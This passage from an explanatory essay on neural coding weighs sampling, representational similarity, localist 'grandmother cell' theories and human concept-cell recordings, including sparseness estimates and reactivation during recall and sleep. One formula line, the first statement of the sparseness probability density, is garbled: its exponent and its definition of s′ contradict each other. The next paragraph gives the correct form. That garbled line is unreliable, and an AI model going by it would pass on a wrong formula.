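where each basis is a small striped pattern at some angle, each activation is how much of it the image contains, and z is the contrast. A faint image is consistent with many combinations of activations, while a high-contrast one narrows them down. Variability should therefore fall as contrast rises. Rotating the stripes should mostly change the average response, since it doesn't make the image any harder to interpret.

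Recordings from anaesthetised cats and awake macaques matched both predictions. Spike counts became less variable at high contrast, even after the researchers corrected for the change in average firing. They had set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to neural data, which limited how much they could adjust the model to fit the recordings. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, also found support for sampling in macaque V1.

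These results are good evidence that variability is related to uncertainty, but weaker evidence for sampling in particular. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, recorded from macaque areas V1 and V2 and proposed a different model, in which average responses represent the features of an image and variability in how strongly neurons amplify their input represents the uncertainty. The sampling and population-code hypotheses may also be compatible. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* describes a combination in which the same neurons take samples and form a population code.

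The same problem comes up with ambiguous pictures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Hoyer and Hyvärinen treat the flipping as sampling, and point out that many neurons in higher visual areas change their firing when the perception changes. They also argue, though they call this weak evidence, that people should be able to keep both cubes in mind at once if the brain could represent a whole distribution at once. Khona and Fiete list the same illusion as an example of a system with two stable states. A noisy network that jumps between two attractors would alternate even if the time it spends in each did not represent a probability.

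Even if sampling is correct, it supports the argument less than it seems to. The states differ from moment to moment because the interpretations differ, so different neurons are again representing different content, unless the thought is the whole distribution. Hoyer and Hyvärinen also predict that variability falls when context removes uncertainty. Neuron states would then vary less during a clear, specific thought of your grandmother than during a vague one. The V1 recordings can't confirm this, because they come from animals looking at pictures.

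### Positions in a space of similarities

The remaining possibility is that a concept depends on its relations to other concepts. Your grandmother is more like your grandfather than like a bicycle, and the population states for the three might differ in the same way. *Representational similarity analysis*, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures these relations. An experimenter records the average population state for each item and makes a table of the distances between every pair of states. The experimenter can then compare this table with one from another day, another brain or an artificial network.

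Suppose two neurons have these firing rates before and after a rotation of the population state by about 37 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y):

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | (10, 0) | (8, 6) |
| Grandfather | (10, 5) | (5, 10) |
| Bicycle | (20, 5) | (13, 16) |

Every neuron state has changed, and the second neuron, which was silent for grandmother, now fires at 6. But the distances are the same as before:

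| | Grandmother | Grandfather | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 0 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Grandfather | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 10 | 0 |

Any rotation of the whole set of states preserves this table. On this view, the neurons for a concept could change completely as long as the neurons for other concepts changed along with them. But the table depends on how distance is measured. As Bau explains for AI models, a different inner product (the operation that defines lengths and angles) changes both the distances and which vectors count as perpendicular.

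The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a theory of this kind in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). He treated each neuron as an axis of a space and each population state as a point in it. In his theory, learning divides the space into regions, and a concept is one of these regions, with typical examples near the middle and doubtful ones near the edges. A region is the concept of a dog because of its position relative to the regions for all other concepts, such as those for wolves, cats and chairs.

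Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this cannot explain how two people share a concept. If each axis is a neuron, then people with different numbers of neurons have spaces with different dimensions, and it makes no sense to ask whether a point in one has the same position as a point in the other. Churchland could instead identify the axes by what they stand for, such as brightness or size. But then he would have to explain what makes an axis stand for brightness in both people, which is the sort of thing the theory was supposed to explain.

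Laakso and Cottrell answered the point about dimensions with an experiment in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). They trained artificial networks to sort colours into categories. The networks received the colours in different formats and had different numbers of hidden units, the neurons between input and output, so their spaces had different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell measured the distances between the hidden states for pairs of colours in each network, then compared these distances across networks instead of the states themselves. This was possible because the number of distances depends on the number of colours, not the number of neurons. The networks had similar patterns of distances.

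Their reply still requires someone to know which row of one table matches which row of the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they had shown both networks the same colours. The distances alone may not be enough to match the rows. If your grandmother and grandfather were both at distance 10 from the bicycle, swapping them would leave the three-item table unchanged. A swap is much less likely to leave a large, irregular table unchanged, but something outside the table still has to connect it to real people and bicycles. The networks had also learned the same task, and people with different experiences may have less similar tables.

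This is also hard to apply to one person who has the same thought twice, because position is defined by distances between population states, and a single state has none. To find out whether Wednesday's thought has the same position as Monday's, an experimenter would need to know the states for many other items on both days. The position of a thought therefore depends partly on states that the network is not in at the time.

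*Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (Raju, 2026) measured how well such tables repeat within a single recording session in mice. Ten mice were shown images of different contrasts. When each table was based on ten neurons and two presentations of each condition, the average correlation between two tables was only 0.04. That alone is weak evidence of change, because even neurons with unchanging statistics would have given about 0.11. But tables from nearby parts of a session were more alike than tables from more distant parts, which suggests that the distances themselves can shift within minutes.

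### What any decoder could find

All these candidates face the objection that they make representation too easy, because almost any state "contains" almost any concept if the decoder can be chosen freely. Suppose an experimenter records 200 population states from 1,000 neurons. If the 200 vectors are linearly independent, as noisy recordings usually are, then for any list of 200 numbers there is a set of weights that produces exactly those numbers. The experimenter could toss a coin for each state, label the heads "grandmother", and find a linear readout that reproduces every label. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly that, under a suitable mapping, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer.

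Testing the decoder on new data rules out the coin tosses, because the weights that fit them will fail on the next 200 states, but it does not solve the whole problem. A sufficiently complicated decoder could recognise your grandmother in new photographs from the activity of the light-sensitive cells in your eyes, since the rest of your brain does, but few people would conclude that your eyes have a concept of your grandmother.

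Allowing only linear decoders would exclude the eye. This restriction is partly justified because a single later neuron can compute roughly a weighted sum of its inputs. But a linear decoder can succeed even if no later neuron actually computes that sum.

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and categories*, accepts that many variables can be decoded from one population and gives a rule for choosing among them. The population represents the variable from which all the other decoded variables can be calculated. For example, if x is the horizontal position of an object and the brain decodes both x and x², the population represents x. You can calculate x² from x, but you can't recover x from x² because squaring removes the sign. The rule can't be used to choose between x and x³, since each can be calculated from the other. Eliasmith then prefers the variable that belongs to a coherent and useful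 scientific theory, so the answer depends partly on facts outside the network.

His theory also ties content to the decoders that define what happens to the representation next. This helps here because the connections to later stages are physical facts, which an experimenter can't choose to fit a hypothesis. To show that a later stage uses a property, an experimenter has to check that behaviour changes as predicted when a change in the population state alters the property, and stays the same when the state changes but the property doesn't. Decoding alone can't establish this, because an experimenter's decoder may rely on activity that has no effect on the rest of the brain.

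The distance table does badly on this test. Suppose a later neuron receives the first neuron's rate minus the second's. Before the rotation, its input is 10 for grandmother, 5 for grandfather and 15 for the bicycle. Afterwards, the inputs are 2, −5 and −3. The table is unchanged, but grandmother has replaced the bicycle as the strongest input, so the later neuron would now respond to the wrong thing. It would get its old inputs back only if its weights changed from (1, −1) to (1.4, −0.2). A later stage receives one population state at a time and never the table, so preserving the distances is not enough to preserve a thought's effects. Raju also found no association between how well the tables repeated and how well the activity predicted the mice's choices, although such small samples could easily hide one.

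The sampling hypothesis risks being trivially true, because any variable activity is a set of samples from some distribution. Orbán and colleagues largely avoid this problem by deriving the distribution from natural images before comparing it with neurons. But their V1 recordings don't test whether later areas treat the spread of the activity as uncertainty, which they would have to do for the brain to use the distribution.

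Attractors are a better candidate, because the network's own connections determine which states lead to the same outcome. Khona and Fiete describe experiments on a premotor area in mice, which had to remember one of two responses for about a second before making it. During the delay, the activity moved towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed it, the activity either returned to the state it had been approaching or jumped to the other one, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. The mouse's response therefore depended on which state the activity approached, and disturbances that the network corrected did not affect it. This is much better evidence that the brain uses these states than a successful decoder would be. But the experiments involved two trained responses instead of a large store of concepts, and they support the kind of population property that most constrains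 the activity of individual neurons.

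## The case for dedicated neurons

Localists think that at least some concepts are represented by particular neurons rather than by a property of the whole population. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, complained that psychologists had underestimated localist models. In his account, a localist model must contain local representations of the things it is about, but it can also contain distributed ones. The reading model with a unit for "time" is therefore localist, even though its letter layer represents words in a distributed way.

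*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) states the requirement more exactly. Each familiar item of the chosen type, such as a familiar face, must have at least one unit that reaches its maximum activity for that item. The unit can also respond to other items, but less strongly. Page imagines a neuron for his great-aunt that would fire fairly strongly for his grandmother, who looked similar, but not for the wrestler Giant Haystacks.

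The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers relied on the same idea when he defended grandmother cells in *Psychological Review* in 2009. He argued that a neuron can respond to several things and still be a grandmother cell, as long as it codes for only one of them. The great-aunt neuron, for example, codes for only one of the two women it responds to.

Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, goes further than either. He counts a neuron as localist if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" whatever the other neurons are doing. This definition includes a retinal cell that detects edges and a letter unit that responds to hundreds of words. Roy concludes that the brain uses localist coding widely, from the earliest stages of sensory processing onwards.

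He emphasizes a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. Epilepsy patients looked at two superimposed pictures while a computer made one or the other clearer, depending on the firing of four neurons that each responded most strongly to a different picture. Patients made the picture they concentrated on fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. A computer could therefore use very few neurons to identify which picture a patient had in mind.

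In Medical Xpress' *Do brain cells need to be connected to have meaning?* (2012), James McClelland, one of the founders of the distributed approach, objected that a neuron can respond to one of four pictures without meaning the thing in that picture. This seems logically right to me, because any neuron that prefers Jennifer Aniston to three alternatives would pass Roy's test, however many untested things it also responds to. David Plaut objects in the same article that the test concerns whether scientists can interpret a neuron, when the debate is about how the brain works. He also thinks nothing could count against Roy's claim, since Roy can treat any puzzling neuron as one that nobody has understood yet.

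A better reason to expect selective neurons is that distributed networks tend to overwrite old associations when they learn new ones quickly, a problem called catastrophic interference. Page argues that this is a serious difficulty for the view that the brain has only distributed codes, because people can remember something after one exposure.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces also helps the case for dedicated neurons. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) starts from the fact that two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Suppose a neuron has 400 inputs, each item is a random pattern of length 1 over those inputs, and the neuron's weights match one item's pattern. Its weighted sum is 1 for that item. For other items, the sum averages zero with a standard deviation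 of 1/√400, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would be ten standard deviations above that average, so one simple neuron could pick its item out of an enormous number of others. Real items are not random, though, and an item similar to the neuron's own, such as a great-aunt who resembles a grandmother, would produce a sum much closer to the threshold.

### A neuron for Jennifer Aniston

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that looked much like this. Their patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. While the patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, the researchers used fine wires to record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region that includes the hippocampus and is critical for memory.

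One neuron fired for seven very different photographs of Jennifer Aniston but not for other actresses or other blonde women. Another fired for Halle Berry in various guises and for her printed name. A later study by the same group found a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer pronouncing it. Researchers now call these neurons *concept cells*.

The discoverers did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some of the neurons responded to more than one person or object. Page notes that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Other neurons in the same region fired for both the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa, or for both a spider and a snake.

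*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) explains such pairs as associations the patient has learned. If you meet two people at the same event, a neuron that fired for one may start to fire for the other. The paper's example is a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in *Rocky* films, so the cell does not simply represent the cast.

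A recent study of the hippocampus and amygdala proposed instead that some of these cells are "feature neurons", which respond to faces that look alike, so a cell that seems to link associated people is really responding to their visual similarity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted a response at two standard deviations above the neuron's baseline. If a neuron's background firing followed a bell curve, it would pass that threshold by chance for about 2.3% of pictures, a higher rate than that of real responses in most MTL neurons. They also find the supposed regions of similar faces arbitrary in shape, with strong responses outside them and weak ones inside. The neurons that responded to single identities took 438 milliseconds to do so, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider too slow for visual perception and more typical of memory.

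Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, and a late response could still come from a neuron that receives visual information indirectly. But responses to written and spoken names are hard to explain by visual similarity, because the words "Halle Berry" don't look like her. Visual similarity might still explain cells that experimenters have tested only with faces.

### How many things one neuron responds to

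A neuron that responds to only one of 100 pictures looks like a grandmother cell but may well not be one. Suppose you know 20,000 people, places and things, and one of your neurons responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. If an experimenter shows you pictures of 100 of the 20,000, chosen at random, the neuron has a 61% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and a 9% chance of responding to two or more. Of such neurons that respond at all, 77% would appear to respond to only one thing.

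In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked backwards from the recordings to the true selectivity. They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person knows that a neuron responds to. If every value of a is equally likely at the start, then after s responses to S pictures the probability density for a is:

p(a) = (S + 1) × [S! / (s!(S − s)!)] × aˢ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, where s′ = s and the last exponent is the number of pictures without a response

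If a neuron responds to s of the S pictures shown, the probability density p(a) that it responds to a fraction a of all things is proportional to a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s). For one response to 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1%, which would be 200 out of 20,000 things.

Waydo and colleagues applied a version of this method to whole recording sessions, so that silent neurons counted too. They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, who saw about 88 pictures per session. They set the response threshold at five standard deviations above baseline. The resulting curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value is probably between 0.2% and 1%.

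The MTL has roughly a billion neurons. At 0.23%, a typical picture activates a little over 2 million of them, and at 0.54% about 5 million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, a neuron with a sparseness of 0.54% responds to between 50 and 150 of them, and one with a sparseness of 0.23% responds to about 23 to 69. Plaut and McClelland quote "2 million neurons" and "50 to 150 objects" together, but the first figure comes from the 0.23% estimate and the second from the 0.54% estimate.

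Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that this is inconsistent with the calculation. A neuron that responds to only one person has a sparseness of one divided by the number of things the patient knows, so even a sparseness of 0.2% would mean the patient knew only 500 things.

The number of responsive neurons is also evidence against dedicated neurons. If each neuron responded to only one item out of 10,000, about 13 of the 1,425 would have responded to any of the pictures, but the sessions averaged 7.9 responsive neurons each, or nearly 270 in total. The localist view could still hold if, as Waydo and colleagues mention, these neurons represent a few hundred recent or familiar things instead of everything the patient knows. Each neuron could then respond to only one or a few of them.

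### Most cells are almost silent

The average sparseness of 0.54% hides large differences between neurons. If every neuron had that sparseness, about 16 per session should have responded, twice as many as did. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction, so the neurons that did respond each responded to more pictures than expected, on average.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, examined this using later recordings, which included 1,194 hippocampal units, with an average of 97 pictures shown per session. They first assumed that all neurons had the same sparseness, then allowed two groups with different values. The predictions below use their fitted values and assume 97 pictures for every unit.

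| Pictures that a unit responded to | Units recorded | Predicted with one group | Predicted with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

A model with one group of units cannot produce both so many silent units and so many units with several responses. In the two-group model, about 6% of hippocampal units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. The model also fits the entorhinal cortex well, but fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

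The small, busy group produces about 62% of all the responses, so experimenters who describe only the cells that respond are describing an unusual sample. The average of 50 to 150 objects per neuron is also misleading, because if a person knows 20,000 things, a neuron in the busy group would respond to about 520 of them and one in the quiet group to about 20. The number of neurons active for each item hardly changes, because about 0.25% of neurons across the two groups still respond to it.

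Twenty things is much closer to one than 520 is, and the true number may be lower still. Electrodes miss many neurons that never fire during a session, which is one reason Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the silent cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raised the mean estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%.

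### A local code that looks distributed

Localists can argue that limited sampling is a problem for their critics too. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys. They found that the number of faces they could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used. They argued that with grandmother cells it should grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, so the code had to be "truly distributed".

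Page tested this reasoning on a localist artificial network he had built. It had 110 units for 110 pictures of faces, and each unit responded most to its own picture and less to others the more they differed from it. He measured up to 14 units at a time, always leaving out the unit for the face on display. The number of faces he could tell apart again grew exponentially as he measured more units. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits per neuron in the monkeys (one bit halves the number of possibilities).

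This happens because weak responses are informative. For example, the great-aunt neuron helps to distinguish a grandmother from a wrestler, although it codes for neither. Page's network also scored 0.85 on a sparseness index, and Rolls and Treves take values above about 0.60 on that index to indicate a very distributed code.

The simulation is a good argument against using these measures to rule out local codes, but it isn't evidence that the monkeys had local codes. Page admits that recordings could hardly settle the question unless they covered most of the relevant neurons and most of the familiar stimuli. The positive evidence he favours most comes from Sakai, Naya and Miyashita (1994), who taught monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns. Some cells responded most strongly to the patterns of one pair, and responded less when the experimenters altered those patterns slightly, as if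 the cells had become tuned to exactly what the monkey had learned.

Other recordings from monkeys give less support to the localist view. McClelland cites Keiji Tanaka, who tested neurons that others had called "monkey paw detectors" and found that they generally responded even better to schematic shapes that nobody would recognise as paws. In a 1992 study by Young and Yamane that used 27 faces, only one of 850 neurons responded strongly to one face and weakly to just one other. Plaut and McClelland point out that this neuron might have responded to other faces if the experimenters had shown more.

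### Toast, tulips and a new kind of bread

Plaut and McClelland's main objections are more theoretical. They complain that Bowers never defines "codes for", and suggest that he must mean where the brain stores its knowledge of a thing, which they think is in the connections between neurons. If so, recordings of activity are weak evidence for Bowers's position, because both local and distributed knowledge can produce selective or widespread activity. McClelland makes the same point about the Saddam Hussein neuron, arguing that a picture of Hussein reminds someone of his crimes because that neuron and many others connect to neurons that help represent those crimes.

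They also doubt that anyone can list the "things" that should have their own neurons. They imagine Bowers eating a slice of toast on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he must have recognised it through his experience of other slices. A localist could propose a neuron for toast in general, but toast varies with the bread, the browning and whether there is Marmite on it, and these differences sometimes matter. Wherever the localist stops adding neurons for subtypes, a single neuron will stand for things that a person can tell apart.

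The localist could instead give every slice its own neuron and say that a new slice activates the neurons for all similar slices. Plaut and McClelland reply that this is no longer a local code for toast, because the knowledge that identifies today's slice is spread over the connections of many units, each of which will help identify many future slices. By Page's definition, the scheme could still be local for the remembered slices, but it is distributed for the new one. It presumably identifies the new slice as toast by something like the total activity of the old slices' neurons, which is a population statistic.

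In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers that his theory applies only to familiar things. McClelland would need a neuron for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he could tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip neuron would be enough, and this tulip's vivid appearance could come from the neurons active at all levels of the visual system.

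This deals with the worry about running out of neurons. But it also means that the experience of one particular tulip is a pattern over many neurons, and only its identification as a tulip is local. Bowers's theory is therefore compatible with a brain in which most of the content of a thought is distributed.

McClelland gives the example of a new bread, baked in thin sheets with sesame and cardamom seeds. He can roughly predict its smell and taste by combining what he knows about other breads, seeds and thin foods. If this works for a bread he has never seen, he asks, why suppose that a familiar bread has its own neuron? Bowers can reply that a neuron becomes dedicated to the bread once it is familiar enough to identify. But the combined representation was already useful when the bread was new, so Bowers still has to explain what the dedicated neuron adds.

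One possible answer is speed and economy, since a later stage could identify the bread from one strong signal without combining all its features again. Plaut and McClelland make a more general complaint in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, their comment on Page's manifesto. They think theorists should let a network learn its own representations instead of deciding in advance what each unit stands for. Bowers replies that some artificial networks do learn highly selective units without anyone assigning the units their meanings.

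He also has a fair complaint about some of the experiments, which used faces the monkeys did not know. In 2017 Chang and Tsao found that neurons in the monkey face system each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 of them together could represent a human face. They took this to rule out neurons for individual faces, but localists do not expect a monkey to have a neuron for a stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same criticism of this line of research in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. A fairer test would use faces the animal had learned to identify.

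### Selective neurons and the first premise

The first premise of the argument about recurring thoughts was that a concept depends on a statistic of many neurons. Concept cells are strong evidence against the idea that single neurons are always uninformative, as they were in the example of 1,000 randomly firing neurons. Someone who sees the Halle Berry neuron fire can make a good guess about what the patient is looking at, but this doesn't show that the neuron is the patient's concept of Halle Berry.

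The patient H.M. had much of his medial temporal lobe removed on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge and meaning. He had lost the kind of tissue that contains concept cells but, unlike Lettvin's Portnoy, largely kept his concepts, which suggests that the concepts don't depend on those cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that concept cells serve mainly to link people, places and things into memories of events, and that they point to more detailed, distributed representations in the neocortex. If they are right, the best-known examples of selective neurons give Bowers less support, though he could still be right about neurons elsewhere, since his theory is mostly about visual recognition.

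As the pool of interchangeable grandmother cells showed, even a local code can satisfy the first premise if its neurons have spare copies. If the rest of the brain responds only when many copies fire, the relevant statistic is their total activity. If one copy is enough, the statistic is the activity of the copy firing most. Many population states meet either condition. The premise becomes trivial only when a single neuron represents the item, because the statistic then depends on that neuron alone. The MTL, with 2 million active neurons per item, is very far from that case.

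In a pool this large, as with the 18,000 mother cells, most of the neurons that fire could differ each time while their total activity barely changed. The recordings do not show that concept cells behave like this, but the method favours reliable neurons. In the data that Magyar and Collins used, patients saw each picture six times, and a neuron that fired on only one of those occasions would be less likely to count as responsive than one that fired on all six. The recordings show that some of the same neurons fire again within a session, but not what share of the whole pool does.

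## Whether the same neurons return at recall

The third premise is that nothing forces the network back to the same state. If nearly all of the activity for a concept returned each time, this premise would be false in practice, even if the mathematics allows other states. Over seconds and hours, much of the evidence counts against the premise.

Most of the evidence concerns *reinstatement*, the return at recall of activity that was present during the original experience. But seeing your grandmother and remembering her are different experiences, and might use different neurons for that reason alone. The most direct test of whether recalling a thought returns the same neuron states is to compare one recall with another, which few experiments do.

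### Film clips that came back to mind

Gelbard-Sagiv, Mukamel and colleagues (2008), in *Internally Generated Reactivation of Single Neurons in Human Hippocampus During Free Recall*, recorded 857 units in 13 epilepsy patients. (A unit is a single neuron or a few neighbours that the electrode cannot separate.) The patients watched film clips lasting 5 to 10 seconds, each shown 5 to 10 times, and then did something else for one to five minutes. They then named whatever clips came to mind, without cues, and recalled about 83% of the clips.

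One unit in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus and closely connected to it, fired at 15.6 spikes per second during a clip from *The Simpsons* and at 2.1 during the other clips. It also fired more when the patient recalled this clip than during recall of any other. The increase began about 1.5 seconds before the patient mentioned *The Simpsons*, so it was not a reaction to hearing the name.

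The same thing happened on average across 154 responsive units in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Their firing rose in the three seconds before a patient reported a clip that the unit had responded to during viewing, and stayed high for another two. It did not rise for clips that the unit had not responded to. This is strong evidence that many of the same neurons fire again at recall, but the average doesn't show how many, because a large increase in some units would produce the same curve as a smaller increase in all of them.

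The result also varied by brain region. In the anterior cingulate, a region of the frontal lobe, 56 units responded selectively to clips during viewing but not during recall. The responses seen during viewing returned weakly in the amygdala and did not return in the parahippocampal gyrus. The patients therefore remembered clips while many neurons that had distinguished those clips during viewing kept firing at their usual rates.

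The 2020 review *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* describes similar findings for other kinds of memory. In one study, firing patterns for particular words returned in the anterior temporal lobe when patients retrieved those words. In another, patients explored a virtual environment, and neurons that had fired at certain locations fired again when the patients remembered items they associated with those locations.

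### Holding a picture in mind

Cerf and colleagues asked patients to produce the neural activity deliberately, by concentrating on one of two superimposed pictures to make it fade in. This could work only if the units that had responded to a picture in an earlier screening session responded again when the patient concentrated on it. But patients saw the target picture for two seconds at the start of each trial, and it was still partly visible in the mixture that followed, so they were not relying on memory alone.

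Patients succeeded in 69% of trials with feedback but, according to *Brainpower* in the Journal of Young Investigators, in less than a third without it. They also improved with practice. They may have been learning to control those particular neurons rather than simply having the same thought again.

In Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Christof Koch, one of the researchers, said that an instruction to think of Clinton excites the neurons that respond to Clinton and suppresses those for Bush, but leaves the vast majority of cells for other people and concepts untouched. The researchers could test this only for neurons near their electrodes.

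### The same person in two stories

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, came closer to comparing two thoughts about the same person. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients over 21 sessions. For each session they chose two people (or two places, in five sessions), at least one of which had made a neuron respond, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas.

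The patients learned all four stories, then retold each one after seeing a picture showing when it took place. They did this 10 to 15 times. During learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person.

The researchers could analyse recall in 14 of the sessions, which contained 22 of these units. Sixteen of the 22 again distinguished between the two people, and none distinguished between the stories. A decoder that used every recorded unit identified the person in 84% of trials during learning and 75% during recall. It identified the story in 46% of trials during learning and 45% during recall, when guessing would give 50%.

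Sixteen out of 22 is 73%, but with a sample this small the true share could easily be anywhere from 52% to 87%. Rey and colleagues suggest that recall sometimes doesn't activate all the neurons for a person. If so, a patient can remember Jackie Chan while some of the neurons that responded to his picture hardly respond.

The strength of the responses is more informative than the number of neurons. Some units responded much more strongly than others, and the researchers measured how well these differences held up between conditions:

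| Conditions compared | Correlation of response strengths across units |
|---|---|
| Two stories during learning | 0.65 |
| Two stories during recall | 0.89 |
| Learning and recall | 0.60 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of values that the other predicts. Responses during learning therefore predicted 36% of the variation between units at recall, while recall of one story predicted 79% of the variation in recall of the other. Remembering a person in two different stories produced very similar patterns, which differed noticeably from the pattern produced by seeing him.

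The figure of 0.89 is probably the best evidence here against the third premise. But it comes from the 16 units that responded most consistently at recall, and each unit's response is an average over many retellings. If a neuron fired strongly in half of the retellings and not at all in the rest, its average could be the same for both stories even though its state kept changing.

Rey and colleagues also looked for neurons that responded to a person in only one story. Among the 704 units with no preference for either person during learning, they found none whose responses differed between stories. Their test should have had a false-positive rate of 1%, so about seven units should have passed by chance. None did, so the test may have been stricter than intended, perhaps because many of these units rarely fired.

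Even with a perfectly sensitive test, the sample could have missed such neurons. If 0.4% of neurons were specific to one of the four stories, a sample of 704 would contain none of them about 6% of the time. That 0.4% would be 0.1% for each story, or a million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe.

### Neurons that depend on the task

A larger study did find neurons that respond to context. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial, a patient read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the picture that best answered it. Each session had 300 trials using four pictures and five questions, so each picture appeared 30 times with each question.

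While the pictures were on the screen, 597 neurons distinguished between pictures and 200 distinguished between questions. Most did only one of these. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired for every picture that followed "Older?". But 73 of the 597 picture neurons (12%) also changed their firing with the question, and in the hippocampus the share was 21%. One of the 73 responded only to a hamburger, and more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life.

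Another 50 neurons, 1.6% of those recorded, responded to particular combinations of picture and question. For example, one fired for a picture of a train only when the question was which image was brighter. Only about three such neurons would have passed the researchers' threshold by chance.

The two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. If 12% of concept-selective neurons are sensitive to context, a sample of 33 will include at most one of them about 8% of the time. Bausch and colleagues also presented each combination more times, which makes small differences easier to detect. They studied a different kind of context too, because a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture, while a story changes only the events around a person.

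Rey and colleagues propose that a memory of meeting someone in a certain place activates one group of neurons for the person and another for the place. This would fit most of the neurons in both studies. If you think of your grandmother in her kitchen on Monday and in her garden on Wednesday, her neurons fire both times, but the population state differs because the kitchen neurons fire only on Monday and the garden neurons only on Wednesday. The modest version of the conclusion, that neuron states can differ when a concept recurs in different thoughts, would then be true and compatible with localism.

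Neurons in the hippocampus appear to be less stable in animals than in humans. In many experiments, these neurons changed their responses in rats and monkeys when the surroundings or the task changed. Rey and colleagues speculate that human neurons are more stable because language gives the hippocampus access to the meaning of a stimulus and not just its appearance. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the species on the same task. Their patients also knew the people in the stories beforehand, and neurons might respond differently to strangers.

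### A story that returns in sleep

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) followed neurons for longer, recording 1,415 units in 17 patients from the evening until the next morning. In a screening session on the first morning, they had found pictures that made particular units respond, and they built each patient a story from up to 12 of these pictures. In the evening the patients learned the story and recalled its contents in order six times. After a night's sleep they recalled them once more and still got 94% of the items right.

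The researchers found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and counted 86 of them as concept cells because they also responded to the written name of what it showed. They measured firing during recall over the five seconds before the correct picture reappeared as feedback, when nothing relevant was visible. Concept cells in the hippocampus fired about 1.5 standard deviations above their average when the patient was recalling the cells' preferred item, and those in the amygdala about 0.75. Those in the parahippocampal cortex showed no significant increase, which agrees with Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues' finding for film clips. Many of the concept cells kept the same preference for at least 24 hours.

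During deep sleep, the hippocampus produces ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity that many researchers think help make memories last. Niediek and colleagues tested whether concept cells for items in the story tended to fire in the same ripples. Spike counts for pairs of these cells had an average correlation of 0.182, compared with 0.040 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The concept-cell average came from only 13 pairs.

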